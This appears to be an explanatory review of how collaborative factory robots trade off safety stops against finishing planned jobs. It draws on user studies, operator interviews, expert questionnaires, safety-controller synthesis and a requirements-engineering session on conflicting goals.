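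Only three of the 28 people disagreed with the statement that they felt safer when the robot waited for them. This supports stopping for people, but it is weak evidence that they would accept unfinished jobs, because the participants were working on the puzzle and didn't need what the robot was doing. The study also did not reliably measure trust, satisfaction or comfort, because the answers to the questions on each weren't consistent enough to form a scale.

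Whether a factory robot stops or slows down for a person can determine which goals it achieves. Suppose the robot has ten minutes to inspect the batch and restock the bins, and its plan takes nine. If a person makes it stop for 90 seconds, it can't restock the bins in time. If slowing down instead reduced the lost time by 36%, as in the experiment, the robot would lose about 58 seconds and could still finish both tasks. The supervisor would get restocked bins, but the operator might feel less safe than with a robot that stops.

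In another experiment, reported in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants worked with a robot that adapted to their intentions and with simpler versions of it. They felt safest in a mode that left them in full control of the robot. One participant felt relatively safe "because the robot wasn't moving on its own". The same mode caused more physical fatigue.

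A robot that changes goals mid-task could have a similar effect, since the person next to it may expect it to go to the bins when it turns towards the batch instead. Neither experiment tested this. If surprise is the problem, announcing the new job before the robot moves might help, without any change to the plan.

### The jobs a robot hands back

When a robot drops a goal, someone else often has to do the work. In the shelf-stocking task of *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023), the robot may pick up an object that is too heavy for it to carry safely. The person then takes the object back and puts it on the shelf, so the shelf still gets stocked as planned.

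Operators may care which job a robot hands back to them. *Assessing MSDs before Introduction of a Cobot* (2023) reports interviews with five operators whose workplace was preparing for a collaborative robot. (MSDs are musculoskeletal disorders, such as back and shoulder injuries.) Two wanted the robot to do the physical handling, and two others wanted it to take over the visual inspection. One of the latter said it was hard to concentrate on inspection all day, whereas packing was automatic. The fifth wanted to keep handling the products with some help from the robot, but wasn't sure what kind.

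If the four-job robot's planner assigns six points to the inspection and eight to the bins, it will drop the inspection first. Two of these five operators would then get back the task they had hoped to lose. The utilities in the planning task reflect what each job is worth to production, but not how tiring it is for the person who takes it over. A designer could add a penalty for handing back an unpopular job, but the interviews suggest that operators wouldn't agree on which job that is.

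The operators also described helping each other and checking whether work was piling up for a colleague. A robot that drops a job at one workstation could therefore increase the load at the next. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, reports survey data that link collaborative robots with higher work intensity, less autonomy, more surveillance and more people working alone. These are associations for collaborative robots in general, so they don't show that dropped goals cause any of these conditions. They still give operators reasons to object to a downgraded plan, and a safety assessment focused on collisions would miss those reasons.

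### Choosing only among safe designs

Berx, Adriaensen and colleagues, in *Assessing System-Wide Safety Readiness for Successful Human–Robot Collaboration Adoption*, describe the trade-off between safety and efficiency as inherent in collaborative robots. A designer can still treat safety as a hard constraint, as with the rule about the shared zone, and compare only the designs that meet it.

Safety-controller synthesis applies this idea to the program that slows or stops a robot. The subject of *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), it generates the controller automatically instead of having an engineer write it by hand. If D is the set of possible controllers, the choice can take the form

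max productivity(d) − w · nuisance(d), over all d in D that meet the safety requirements,

where nuisance means disruption such as needless stops and alarms, and w is how much the designer wants to avoid it. Changing w can make the robot stop more or less often, but it can't select a controller that fails the safety requirements, because that controller is no longer among the options.

Pereira and colleagues' two robots were both designed to avoid touching anyone while moving, so a factory could choose between them on other grounds. A factory that values output could choose the one that slows down, and a factory whose staff are uneasy around robots could choose the one that stops. A robot that ignored people would lose no time, but its productivity wouldn't make it an acceptable choice.

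The result depends on how reliably the system recognizes danger. In a simulation, Kuzmenko and Shvai compared a filter that forbids the robot to comply when the risk is high with a method that allows a limited number of violations during training. With the filter, 1.3% of risky commands still led to a violation under normal conditions, and 8.3% did in harder tests with unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, although they write in their abstract that the filter "eliminates unsafe compliance". The figures for the other method were 1.5% and 8.9%. Errors in the risk estimates probably explain some of the violations that occurred with the filter, since it can't block a command that the system wrongly judges safe.

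Safety requirements for a robot that can drop goals must also define a safe state. If the controller only prevents collisions, it will allow a plan that leaves a machine's guard off. To rule out that hazard, the engineer would have to add a requirement such as "the machine can't start without its guard". The robot could still drop the job of fitting the guard, but the machine would then stay idle, and the supervisor can weigh that lost production against the other jobs.

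### What technical experts ask for

*Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* (2024) describes a questionnaire with the largest group of engineers and technical staff in this evidence. Sixty-four people began it in spring 2023, and the analysis included 31 of them, from nine European countries. All 31 worked with collaborative robots at the time or had worked near them in the previous five years. Thirteen were technical managers, 11 were technical specialists, and seven worked in human resources or in health, safety and environment. At most seven therefore worked mainly on safety, and the results don't separate their answers from the others'.

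The experts read about three uses of robots and described the technical, safety and social issues they saw in each. For vehicle assembly, they wanted the system to predict collisions from people's movements and adjust the robot's speed. For the warehouse, they wanted to keep operators out of the robot's area during hazardous operations, such as holding a large load high up, and asked for measures to stop the motors instantly. For vineyards, they prioritized the robot's ability to halt immediately in both typical and unusual situations.

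All these demands would interrupt the robot's work, so the experts evidently expect it to lose some production for safety. But the questionnaire was about which safety issues deserve attention, so respondents had no reason to mention the production lost to a stop. It had no questions about how many stops would be too many, which job the robot should drop after a stop, or whether the robot should make that choice itself.

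The experts also rated statements about trust from 1 to 5. They agreed most strongly that collaborative robots do exactly as instructed (an average of 4.10). A robot that drops goals would sometimes not do this, at least not literally. The experts might trust such a robot less, or they might count "do as much as you can by ten o'clock" as an instruction it had followed. Their lower scores for giving robots critical tasks suggest some caution about relying on them where a dropped job would do harm.

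They felt fairly safe around these robots, averaging 3.9 out of 5, but that confidence may not always be justified. *Stakeholders’ perspectives on safety-related human–robot collaborative scenarios* (Berx, Brescia and colleagues, 2023) used a questionnaire and interviews and found that key stakeholders still significantly underestimate safety issues when they introduce such robots on new production lines. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the belief that collaborative robots are inherently safe. Even a technically experienced group's approval of a downgraded plan therefore does not prove that the plan is safe.

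### Three engineers and a patient who withdraws consent

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which engineers negotiated which of several conflicting goals to give up. Their system was a network of sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs, not a robot. Two experts in requirements engineering, the discipline of deciding what a system has to do, met with the engineer responsible for the network.

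The conflict arises when a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule forbids continuing outdoor tracking after the switch. Another requires the system to carry out outdoor tracking within 300 seconds once it has started. A program that checks rules for contradictions had found this pair and shown it to the participants. In planning terms, the rules set two goals that the system could achieve separately but not together.

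The network's engineer argued that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function, and the participants rejected both stopping the monitoring and simply reporting a failure. They agreed instead to make the collected data anonymous and change how the system transmits it. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

The patient had asked for less monitoring to protect their privacy and would get anonymous monitoring instead, which may not be what they wanted. No patient took part in the session. Silva Junior and colleagues say that resolving such conflicts requires both technical and non-technical stakeholders, and describe their study as preliminary.

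The method distinguishes "hard ethics", such as safety and certification, which are non-negotiable, from "soft ethics", such as privacy and autonomy, which allow controlled trade-offs. This resembles the difference between hard and soft goals, or between the top and bottom of a priority order. Three engineers used the distinction to reach an agreement in the session, but other engineers might classify the same concerns differently.

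The objection to stopping a health monitor doesn't carry over to a factory robot. A monitor that stops leaves the patient unobserved, but a robot arm is usually safer standing still than moving. Engineers who judge a stop by what happens to people may therefore oppose it in one system and demand it in another. The same criterion applies to a safe hold, since a robot that stops with a heavy load above someone's head hasn't reached a safe state.

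### Do the two groups disagree?

The researchers asked operators and engineers different questions, so these studies don't show that operators care about comfort and engineers about collision avoidance. Pereira and colleagues asked their participants how safe they felt and whether waiting annoyed them, while the experts answered questions about design problems in the European questionnaire. If the experts had assembled the jigsaw puzzle, they might also have preferred the robot that stops.

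Berx, Brescia and colleagues report in their summary that stakeholders differ in how aware they are of safety issues, but they could still agree on what to do once they recognized a problem. Callari and colleagues spoke to 39 people from industry, research and other organisations and found a tension between technical efficiency and human wellbeing. They describe it as something organisations have to manage, and an engineer or a manager can feel both sides of it at once. None of these findings shows that operators and safety engineers differ on which goals they would let a robot drop.

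Managers may also decide which goals a robot gives up. Curzi and colleagues interviewed 26 middle managers in European manufacturing companies and found that these managers help determine how people and robots initially divide the work. A manager who sets the robot's priorities at that stage could decide which jobs it will drop long before an operator or safety engineer sees a plan.

A fairly simple study could test whether operators and safety engineers accept different results by showing both groups the same three cases. In the first, the robot loads the fixture and refits the guard, but skips the inspection and doesn't restock the bins. In the second, it loads the fixture and restocks the bins but leaves the guard off, so the machine stays locked. The third is the same except that anyone can start the machine with the guard off. Each person would say whether they accept the result and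 what they would change. Because the robot does the same work in the last two cases, any difference between those answers would come from the missing lock, not the unfinished jobs.
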